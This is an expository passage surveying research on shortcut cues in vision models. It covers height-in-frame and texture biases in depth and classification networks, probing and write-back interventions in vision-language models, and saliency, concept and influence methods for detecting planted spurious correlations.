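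This is good evidence that networks can favour texture when both cues are equally reliable, but weaker evidence about the cause. A network with no convolution showed the same tendency. The result could also depend on these particular stripes and dots being easy to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The texture-only pictures are also flawed, because Kayyam covered the whole image with texture to avoid revealing a shape, which gave the network more texture than it received in training.

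The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Kayyam's paper, *Position*, attributes most evidence for shape bias to local fragments of objects. Burgert and colleagues also found that the basic ResNet-50 depended much more on local than on global shape. In their 6 by 6 grid, each piece was about 37 pixels wide. Both sides could accept that such networks depend on patterns of roughly this size and still disagree about whether those patterns count as shape.

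Some recent papers still treat texture bias as an established flaw of CNNs. One is Girija's *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), which offers a method to reduce the bias. *The Shape of Events* (2026) is more careful, describing its cue-conflict result as a shift in preference and using shuffled pictures as a separate test.

### Testing reliance on ground contact

The same distinction applies to depth networks. The pasted-car tests mainly show which cue the network follows when position and size disagree. To measure how much ordinary accuracy depends on the ground contact point, an experimenter could hide the lower edge of cars in rendered street scenes, say with a low wall, and see how much the distance error grows. As a control, an object of the same size and colour as the wall could cover an equal area at the top of the car. Otherwise, a larger error might only mean that the network has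 trouble with partly hidden cars.

If the error did not grow, the network might still use ground contact but switch to apparent size when it can't see the lower edge. The experimenter would then have to make size uninformative too, for example by using boxes of random sizes. The wall also touches the ground closer to the camera than the car does, so a network might use the wall's lower edge instead of the car's and estimate too short a distance. A blurred strip over the car's lower edge would avoid this false cue, but it would look less like the network's training images.

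## Probing: what vision-language models represent and what they use

Edited images can show which cue decides a model's answer, but not whether the model also had better information that it didn't use. To find that out, researchers examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Much of this work on depth concerns vision-language models (VLMs). In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into hundreds of tokens, each covering a small region. A language model then passes these tokens and the words of the question through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long.

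### Training a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. Zou and Marttinen used one to read which of two objects is closer to the camera. They averaged the hidden states of the tokens that cover object A, did the same for object B, and took the difference, $d = c_A - c_B$. They then rescaled each number in $d$ by its mean and spread in the training data, which gives $\tilde d$. From this the probe computes the probability that A is closer:

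$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde d + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, using pairs whose order is known, so that $p$ is high when A is closer and low when B is closer. A small penalty discourages large weights. The probe is linear because it only multiplies and adds before $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers, with $\tilde d = (0.5, -0.4)$, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The total is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the probe gives an 80% probability that A is closer. The researchers score the probe on pairs not used to train it, where guessing would get 50%. They repeat the procedure at each layer to find where the depth order becomes readable.

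### What a high probe score can mean

A probe is itself a learner, so it can reach a high score by working out the answer from something other than the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk in a language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its hidden state. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict that label. Grammar doesn't help with random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the scores is the probe's selectivity:

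$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right, and the difference, its selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high score on parts of speech is weaker evidence about the hidden states because the network could memorise more of the random labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

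*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that hidden states can't contain the random labels used in the control task. If a state identifies a word precisely, even a simple probe can look up the word's label, so high accuracy on the control task doesn't prove that the probe is too powerful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property.

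A low probe score is also hard to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes probes of 14 vision encoders, with each probe retrained 1,000 times on shuffled answers to show what scores chance would produce. A score near that level means the probe recovered little information. The encoder could still hold the information in a form the probe can't read, or averaging over the whole image could have removed it.

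The most important control for a depth probe is to check how well depth can be predicted from the objects' positions and sizes in the picture, without the model. When objects stand on a floor, their height in the frame nearly determines their distance, so a probe could succeed by reading position alone. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested this on rendered scenes of simple shapes on a flat floor. A linear probe of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM, predicted the objects' depths with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same kind of probe reached 0.87 from exact pixel measurements alone, and a more flexible predictor reached 0.95 from the same measurements. The VLM probe's score is therefore no evidence that the model represents more about depth than can be predicted from the objects' positions and sizes.

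### Six cues in twenty vision models

Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, used probes to look for individual depth cues in 20 vision models. They gave each cue its own task:

| Cue | What the probe had to find |
|---|---|
| Elevation | the horizon line |
| Light and shadow | whether a shadow belongs to an object |
| Occlusion | whether something partly hides an object |
| Perspective | the point where parallel lines meet |
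| Size | which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Texture gradient | which of two patches of a textured surface is closer |

The elevation task covers only part of the ground rule, which needs both the horizon and the point where the object touches the ground. A model could encode the horizon well and never relate an object's position to it. The researchers added a useful safeguard to the texture task by flipping its images at random, so that the higher patch was not always the farther one.

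Danier and colleagues used small neural networks as probes because they saw no reason to expect the answers to be a linear function of the hidden states. Such probes can learn more of a task on their own than linear probes can. To check how much could be inferred from the objects' positions alone, they replaced the model's features with pixel coordinates and used those scores as a floor.

Depth Anything V2, which was trained to estimate depth, had the best average over the six tasks. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were among the top five without that training, and CLIP came last. Models that did well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well, but their performance on the cues had little relation to how well they classified photographs. This is consistent with models using these cues to judge depth, but a model with better features for geometry in general would also do well on both.

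Danier and colleagues came closer to testing a cause by training DINOv2 on the cue tasks and then measuring how well a linear probe could estimate indoor depth from its features. The share of pixels within 25% of the true depth fell slightly, from 87.8% to 87.1%. It rose to 88.5% when they joined the new features to the old ones. Adding random noise instead gave no such gain, so learning the cues helped slightly.

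Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, point out that most DepthCues images don't isolate the cues. In a sample of 100, occlusion, height in the picture, relative size and linear perspective each appeared in 60 to 80% of the images. They built scenes with only one or two cues and asked 12 VLMs whether an odd object was closer or farther than the rest. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 56%, no better than guessing. Depth Anything V2 did better on these images, so at least some of them contained usable information. In early trials that offered "not sure" as an option, the VLMs almost always chose it.

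### Benchmarks that reward "higher means farther"

VLMs do much better on ordinary photographs, where several cues usually agree. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) counted how often the rule "higher in the image means farther away" gives the right answer on such photographs. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of indoor scenes, the farther object was higher in 976 depth questions (81%) and lower in 129 (11%), and the heights were too similar to tell in the other 101. The rule would therefore be right for 976 of the 1,105 unambiguous pairs, or 88%. In CV-Bench, another common benchmark, it would be right for 363 of 428, or 85%.

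These figures treat each question as a choice between two objects. But EmbSpatial-Bench's depth questions offer four options, so the rule's score on the full question could differ, and a model that guesses gets about 25%.

Every model that Min and colleagues tested did worse when the rule gave the wrong answer. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the difference ranged from 20 to 42 points. Even Qwen3-VL-235B, a very large open model, answered 73.3% of the questions correctly when the rule gave the right answer and 41.7% when it didn't. Its overall score doesn't show this difference because few questions contradict the rule.

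Photographs that contradict the rule could also be harder for other reasons, such as the farther object being partly hidden. To separate height from depth, Min and colleagues rendered a square corridor, SpatialTunnel, in which objects can sit on the floor, the walls or the ceiling. The ceiling reverses the height cue, a case that van Dijk and de Croon's road images could not test. Min and colleagues kept two objects at fixed distances and moved each through 16 positions around the corridor, making 12 versions of each combination, or 3,072 images in total. They asked the models about each image in four ways, so that a habit of answering "yes" would not help.

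Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, gave the correct answer an average probability of 77.6% when the farther object was higher and 36.0% when it was lower. The distances were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that height itself affects the answer.

Some commercial models are less affected. GPT-5.2 scored 67.3% and 55.2% in its default setting, but 98.0% and 92.2% when it reasoned before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better when the rule failed.

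Dan tested newer models on CV-Bench's photographs. Claude Opus 5.5 got 98.2% of the depth questions right, GPT-5.5 got 95.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 95.7%. In 88 of the 600 photographs, the object with the lower bottom edge was the farther one. The models were 10, 18 and 22 points less accurate on these than on the other 512, and these 88 accounted for 60 to 82% of each model's errors. But when Dan rendered objects on pedestals so that height in the image was misleading, the three models got 16, 16 and 15 of 16 questions right. Dan suggests that the errors may come from photographs in which it is hard to see what the objects stand on. If so, these models judge depth from the ground when it is visible and from height in the image otherwise.

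### Directions for height and distance

Min and colleagues also looked inside the models for the confusion of height and distance. They asked each question twice with the objects swapped, such as "Is A above or below B?" and "Is B above or below A?", and subtracted one question's last-token hidden state from the other's. The image is the same for both questions, so the difference should mainly reflect the relation between the objects. They averaged these differences over many images to get one direction $\mu$ for each of "above", "below", "far" and "close".

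Their entanglement index compares these directions using the cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites:

$$E = \tfrac14\big[\cos(\mu_{\text{above}}, \mu_{\text{far}}) + \cos(\mu_{\text{below}}, \mu_{\text{close}}) - \cos(\mu_{\text{above}}, \mu_{\text{close}}) - \cos(\mu_{\text{below}}, \mu_{\text{far}})\big].$$

"Above" and "below" pointed in almost opposite directions, as did "far" and "close", so all four terms contribute about equally to $E$, which is roughly the cosine between "above" and "far". An index of 0.55 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, while independent directions would be 90 degrees apart. "Left" and "right" were nearly independent of both height and distance.

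The table gives the index and behaviour of several models, some before and after further training on 2 million spatial questions. The EmbSpatial columns show accuracy, and the tunnel columns show the average probability of the correct answer, both in per cent.

| Model | EmbSpatial, rule right | EmbSpatial, rule wrong | Tunnel, rule right | Tunnel, rule wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 0.28 |
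| Molmo-7B, more training | 65.3 | 39.5 | 70.3 | 63.0 | 0.47 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 50.4 | 47.1 | 0.54 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, more training | 60.7 | 41.1 | 87.5 | 74.9 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 77.6 | 36.0 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, more training | 60.9 | 24.0 | 64.8 | 35.3 | 0.47 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 81.6 | 77.0 | 0.36 |

The index is positive for every model, which fits their behaviour, but it doesn't predict how strongly a model depends on height. The original Molmo has the lowest index, yet on EmbSpatial-Bench it loses more accuracy than the original NVILA when the rule fails.

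Min and colleagues had better results with another measure, how consistent the "far" direction was from one image to the next. Models with a more consistent direction in the tunnel scenes were more accurate on photographs that contradicted the rule, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 on the two benchmarks. However, many of the models were versions of the same three, so this is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were unrelated. The hidden states also come from the last token, where the model is about to answer, so the overlap between "above" and "far" could be a result of the shortcut instead of its cause.

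### More training data can help or hurt

Training on more spatial data had mixed effects on the bias, although Min and colleagues conclude that it makes the bias grow. NVILA's accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench questions that contradict the rule fell from 27.1% to 15.5% after 80,000 extra questions, but was 41.1% after 2 million. On CV-Bench it rose from 40.0% to 93.8%. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench instead rose on questions where the rule works and fell to 24.0%, about chance, on questions where it fails.

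If the added questions are as skewed as the benchmarks, they will often reward the height rule too, which may explain why a little extra training can make a model worse. A small gap can also result from guessing. The original NVILA had almost no gap in the tunnel because it was close to guessing in both cases. Further training raised both scores but widened the gap.

The pattern was similar for apparent size. In a version of the tunnel where the researchers varied the objects' sizes, training on 2 million questions raised Molmo's average score from 58.9% to 80.1%, but the gap between scenes where size agreed with depth and scenes where it was misleading grew from 6 to 25 points.

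RoboRefer started from the same base model as NVILA and trained on more than 20 million samples, some with measured depth. It had a high score and a small gap in both versions of the tunnel. Because the amount and the kind of data both changed, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### The right order inside, the wrong answer outside

Zou and Marttinen tested whether models that answered wrongly still represented the correct depth order. Each rendered room held two simple objects, many of them floating in the air. In 500 scenes, height and apparent size both agreed with depth, so the closer object was lower and looked larger. In another 500, the closer object was higher and both looked equally large. In a third set of 500, the closer object looked smaller and both were at the same height.

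The researchers tested eleven VLMs from five families. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the closer object in 94.4% of scenes when the size and height cues agreed with depth, in 50.2% when size misled and in 42.8% when height misled. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 7.4% when height misled, so it almost always chose the lower object. Misleading height reduced accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models. The lower the researchers placed the farther object, the more likely a model was to call it closer.

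They trained the probe on a separate set of scenes in which neither height nor size predicted depth. A probe that relied on either cue would have done badly in training, so this addresses the problem shown by Dan's pixel measurements. In the scenes where height was a misleading cue, the probe's direction gave the correct depth order in 99.0% of cases, but the model answered only 42.8% correctly. The model therefore represented depth order in a simple form, but in most of these scenes that information did not determine its answer.

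Something other than height and size must have provided this information. The rendered rooms contained fog that thickened with distance, so the probe may have relied partly on how pale an object looked. Paleness is a legitimate depth cue, but using it does not require a full representation of the room's layout. In real photographs, which have no artificial fog, the probe was right for 83 to 92% of pairs, depending on the layer.

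Two controls support the claim that the probe read depth from the image. When the researchers replaced photographs that had misleading heights with a grey image, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%. The probe also did almost as well on pairs of categories that had not appeared together in training (84.4%) as it did overall (84.5%), which suggests that it had not just learned which kinds of object are usually closer, such as cups rather than sofas.

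### Writing the depth order back

A probe shows only that information is available. To test whether it can affect the answer, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. Zou and Marttinen did this with a method they call write-back. They converted the probe's weights into a direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of hidden states. For each new image they computed

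$$z = v \cdot (c_A - c_B),$$

which is positive when the model's hidden states indicate that A is closer. They then changed the hidden state $h$ of every token belonging to the two objects:

$$h' = h + \alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v \ \text{ for A}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v \ \text{ for B}.$$

Here $m$ is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The two changes push the objects apart along $v$, so the readout grows in magnitude from $z$ to $z + 2\alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)$. The later layers then run as usual. The sign comes from the model's own hidden states rather than the true order, so write-back strengthens the wrong order if the readout is wrong.

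In the rendered scenes with misleading heights, write-back raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4%, closing about half of the gap to the readout's 99.0%. With misleading sizes, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 90.8%. Random directions had almost no effect, and reversing $v$ pushed the answers the other way. Changing the last token instead of the objects raised accuracy only to 47.6% with misleading heights. Telling the model in the prompt to avoid the two cues lowered its accuracy to 36.0%.

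The results for other models vary a great deal. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after write-back.

| Model | Rendered, height misleads | Photographs, height misleads | Photographs, cues agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 89.2 → 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0 → 84.4 | 69.4 → 77.8 | 89.2 → 86.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
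| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6 | 54.9 → 53.5 | 84.6 → 84.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 85.2 → 78.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |

The gains on photographs are modest. Qwen3-VL-8B gets only eight more of the 144 pairs in the middle column right. Write-back also lowered the model's accuracy on CV-Bench from 95.7% to 93.5%, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a way to fix the model.

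In photographs with misleading heights, the probe read the correct depth order from Gemma-4-12B in 83% of cases, about as often as from Qwen3-VL-8B. But write-back hardly improved Gemma's answers and sometimes made them worse. When the cues agreed with depth, most of the errors that write-back introduced occurred even though the probe had read the right order. A probe can therefore read depth from a direction that the model doesn't use to judge depth.

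*When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) reports a related intervention on Qwen3-VL. A linear probe could read the depth of each image region well at the language model's first layer, but its error was twelve times as large at the last layer. Adding depth features from a separate vision encoder at the first layer raised accuracy on indoor depth questions by 13.1 points. The paper takes this gain as evidence that the model had not simply failed to perceive depth, but new depth information would also help a model that had none. Write-back provides better evidence because it amplifies only what the model has already computed.

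### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can improve a model's answers, and so appear to release hidden knowledge, without making the model use the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found such a case in Qwen2.5-VL-7B when testing whether it could tell where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. For "above" or "below", the model was right 58.5% of the time, although a probe could read the correct answer from its hidden states 94.1% of the time. Strengthening the relevant direction raised the model's accuracy to 79%.

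Then they replaced every image with a grey rectangle. Accuracy before the intervention stayed about the same, at 59.6%, and the intervention still raised it by 19 points, compared with 21 with the real images. The model had mostly been answering "above" regardless of the picture, and the intervention changed that. The grey images show that the information in the direction was not visual, even though removing the direction had reduced accuracy to chance, which would normally suggest that the model needed that information.

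For questions about "in front" or "behind", grey images instead raised the model's accuracy, from 31.4% with the real image to 45.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The model was using the real image, but often got the wrong answer from it. The same model correctly answered questions in another benchmark about which object was closer to the camera, so the problem seems to depend on the type of question.

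The objection about habits applies less to Zou and Marttinen's result, because a fixed preference for one answer could not produce the pattern they found. Their write-back changes direction from image to image, according to a readout that becomes much less accurate when a grey image replaces the real one.

Their result is also limited by the strength of the push. In the rendered scenes they used $\alpha = 1$, so the vector they added to each object's tokens was as long as an average hidden state. This shows that the depth direction can change the answer when they amplify it greatly, but not how much it contributes when the model runs normally.

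Dan swapped the depth values of two objects in the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, so the size of each edit came from the scene. Even at four times the actual difference, the swap changed only 6.7 to 8.8% of the answers, compared with 2.1 to 2.9% for random edits. All the objects stood on the floor, so these edits can't separate an object's depth from its height in the picture. But they suggest that the information a probe reads easily has only a weak influence on these models' answers.

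## Explanations of errors when the cue is unknown

Researchers must have a cue in mind before they can move a car up a picture, repaint a cat or train a probe. Van Dijk and de Croon got the idea of testing vertical position from geometry, but not the idea of testing shadows. Explanation tools analyse a trained model's answer to an image and indicate what the answer depended on, so in principle they could reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

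### Saliency maps, concept vectors and training examples

A saliency map gives every pixel a number for its importance to the model's answer, usually drawn as a heat map. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

$$M(x) = |\nabla_x F_k(x)|,$$

where $x$ is the image and $F_k$ is the model's score for class $k$. A pixel gets a high value if a small change in its brightness would change the score a lot. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals while tracing the score back to the pixels.

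A concept vector represents a property that many images share, such as stripes. In a method called TCAV, the user collects images with and without the property and trains a linear probe to separate their hidden states. The probe's weights form a direction $v$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is then

$$\nabla_h F_k(h)\cdot v,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state of an image. If the result is positive, pushing the hidden state towards the concept raises the score for the class.

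A third kind of explanation ranks training images by influence, an estimate of how much the model's error on a test image would change if a training image were given more weight in training. If the most influential training images for an X-ray with a hospital's tag in the corner mostly have the same tag, the model may be using the tag.

Saliency maps were designed for models that give one answer per image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) points out that they don't apply directly to depth networks, because one set of highlighted pixels can't explain a separate prediction for every pixel. A researcher could instead use a map to explain the average depth predicted for one car. But if the map highlighted the car's lower edge, the network might be using the edge's height in the frame, its darkness or the shape of the tyres. The map only shows where the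 evidence is, so the researcher would still have to change each property to find out which one matters.

### Models with planted cues

Early demonstrations of explanation tools were encouraging. In one, a tool showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In other studies, people struggled to find a model's faults with such tools. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) suggest that the results conflict because the successes often involved a cue that the researchers already knew or suspected.

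To test this, they planted shortcuts in models during training. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, and then added the same cue to test images of other classes. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class that had the cue in training, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for any of the three cues.

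They compared saliency maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for two unrelated photographs. As a rule of thumb, they considered 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. The table shows how closely the maps for hand X-rays containing the cue matched an ideal map that highlights only the cue.

| Method | Model relies on tag | Clean model, tag in image | Model relies on blur |
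|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when a model relied on it, but they also highlighted it for clean models, which did not use it. In the dog pictures, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71). Someone who saw a bright spot on the tag could therefore easily conclude that a clean model relied on it.

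The maps did much worse with blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. The blur figures are less certain than those for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix seems to report the same comparison with values between 0.49 and 0.92.

A user who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of reliant and clean models on such images, and concluded that the user could not detect the reliance from the maps. But the maps did differ on hand X-rays, where the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Knowing how much the maps of two clean models differ would help in interpreting these scores. In any case, a user with only one model and one map cannot make this comparison.

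The concept method gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for each cue, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores did not reveal that a model relied on a planted cue. They also tried finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

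Influence rankings worked if the user happened to choose a test image that contained the cue, but they could also give false confidence. A common check on these rankings is whether the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image. Models with a planted shortcut scored better on this check because images in the shortcut's class have the cue in common.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Without explanations, people who didn't know about possible cues gave both the clean and the reliant models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps or concept scores, the median stayed at 4 for clean models and fell to 3 for reliant ones. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the reliant models.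 Even among people who had been told about possible cues, only those shown concept scores rejected the reliant model, giving it a median rating of 2.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argued that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation. To show this, they calculated the measures for artificial saliency maps. Ideal maps scored 1.000 for detecting a known cue, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965, so a map could score high without containing any information.

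They replaced the human user with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that rely on it and 100 clean models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. For any type of explanation, a score of 50% is no better than guessing. The artificial ideal maps scored 82% and the noise scored 51%.

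They then tested real explanations of models that classify simple shapes in the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image.

| Dataset and explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, saliency maps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| dSprites, influential examples | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| dSprites, concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
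| 3dshapes, saliency maps | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3dshapes, influential examples | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3dshapes, concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

All the scores are above 50%, so the explanations contain information about the shortcut. This was true even for images that had no planted cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a model that relied on the shortcut from saliency maps of such images at least 98% of the time, although the maps showed nothing a person would recognise as a warning.

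These results are consistent with the user study because the classifier, unlike the participants, had learned from 70 models with the same planted cue. Someone who doesn't suspect a cue can't produce those examples. The classifier might also have detected some other effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the cue. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for ways to extract this hidden information.

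### Comparing many explanations

A single saliency map can be misleading, but a pattern across thousands of maps may stand out. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, which looks for such patterns. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains, the method groups the saliency maps of many images into clusters, each of which may correspond to a different strategy. If a cluster of maps for one class highlights only a corner, a person can look at the images and see what is there. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes this as partial automation, because a person still has to inspect the clusters.

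The same idea works for sound. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings that explanations mark as important. People can then listen to these sounds. This revealed that one model used laughter to detect applause, in data that the researchers had selected to contain such links.

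Some newer methods also propose names for what they find. *S²COPE* (2026) used a vision-language model to describe almost 30,000 photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches appear with benign lesions. The method produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given the name of the artefact. Before any correction, adding a patch to pictures of malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly caused it to misclassify 74.9% of them. Retraining a simple classifier on filtered data lowered the rate to 59.9%. The researchers used patch labels to choose which concepts to filter out, so the repair, unlike the naming, was not automatic.

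### Using mistakes to rank concepts

A list of concepts is more useful if it ranks the suspicious ones first. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) rank concepts by examining how a model's internal activations would have to change to correct its mistakes. Their method needs the correct class of each test image, but no labels for possible shortcuts.

It first builds a set of concepts for each class. It takes the images that the model assigns to the class, cuts them into patches, enlarges the patches and runs them through the model. The activations form a table $A$ with one row per patch, which the method approximates as

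$$A \approx UW^\top,$$

where $U$ and $W$ contain no negative numbers. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one patch. Because nothing can be negative, the method builds every patch by adding concepts together, which tends to make them easier to interpret. People can then look at the patches in which a concept is strongest.

The second step uses the model's mistakes. Let $a$ be the activations for a misclassified image and $L$ the model's loss for the correct answer. The method moves the activations in the direction that reduces the loss,

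$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $d$ is the step size, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It then checks which concepts are active before and after the step.

Suppose a model recognises waterbirds partly by the sea behind them. When it misses a waterbird, the bird is there but the sea probably isn't, so the correction adds the sea concept. When it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, there is probably sea in the picture, and the correction removes it. The bias score of a concept is

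$$S = \tfrac12\,(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{mistaken}}),$$

where $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the net share of missed images in which the step adds the concept, and $E_{\text{mistaken}}$ is the net share of mistaken images in which the step removes it. For example, if the sea concept goes from active in 10% of missed waterbirds to 80%, and from 90% of mistaken landbirds to 30%, the score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts above 0.55 as suspicious.

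On Waterbirds, where the background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, the patches for concepts above the threshold averaged more than 80% background. An automatic labelling tool gave one landbird concept labels such as "bamboo". The researchers then removed the suspicious concepts from the model's activations when it classified new images. They did the same on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, for a model that had to detect blond hair and could use gender as a shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst.

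| Treatment | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Suspicious concepts removed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Same number of random concepts removed | 43.7% | 45.4% |

Methods that use labels for the shortcut and retrain the model reach 87 to 93% on Waterbirds, although with a larger network. The new method is therefore a weaker fix, but it can provide an initial list of possible shortcuts when no such labels are available.

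Some results are less encouraging. On CelebA, none of the concepts corresponded closely to gender. They showed lips, eye make-up, and the shape and length of hair, from which a person would have to guess the shortcut. In a test with coloured digits, removing the suspicious concepts lowered accuracy on the worst group from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, probably because the concepts mixed colour with shape. The method also raised a few false alarms, flagging on average one or two of about 80 candidate concepts in digit models that had not learned to use colour.

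The method also depends on the model making mistakes that reveal the shortcut. Vitry and colleagues note that it works best with enough misclassified images, and that accurate models may need special test images to produce them. If images that violate an assumption are rare, an ordinary test set may contain no such mistakes. Reliance on height in the frame would be especially hard to find, because cutting out and enlarging patches probably removes information about their original position.

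### Concept circuits in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts in the connections between concepts inside vision transformers. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using only a few active features at a time. Each feature ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as wheels or windows. People interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

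A feature $s$ in an earlier layer adds a vector to the transformer's computation, and a feature $t$ in a later layer responds to a certain direction. If $D_s$ is the total that $s$ adds in the layers between them, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ responds to, the connection between them has the weight

$$w_{s\to t} = D_s \cdot e_t.$$

This number depends on the trained weights and not on any particular image. But two features can have a large weight and hardly ever be active in the same image. For a better measure of how the model normally works, Chen and colleagues multiply the weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

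$$\hat w_{s\to t} = \Pr(s \text{ and } t \text{ active})\; w_{s\to t}.$$

Replacing ten strongly connected concepts per class with their average values reduced CLIP's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes from 60% to 22%. Replacing random concepts did not reduce it.

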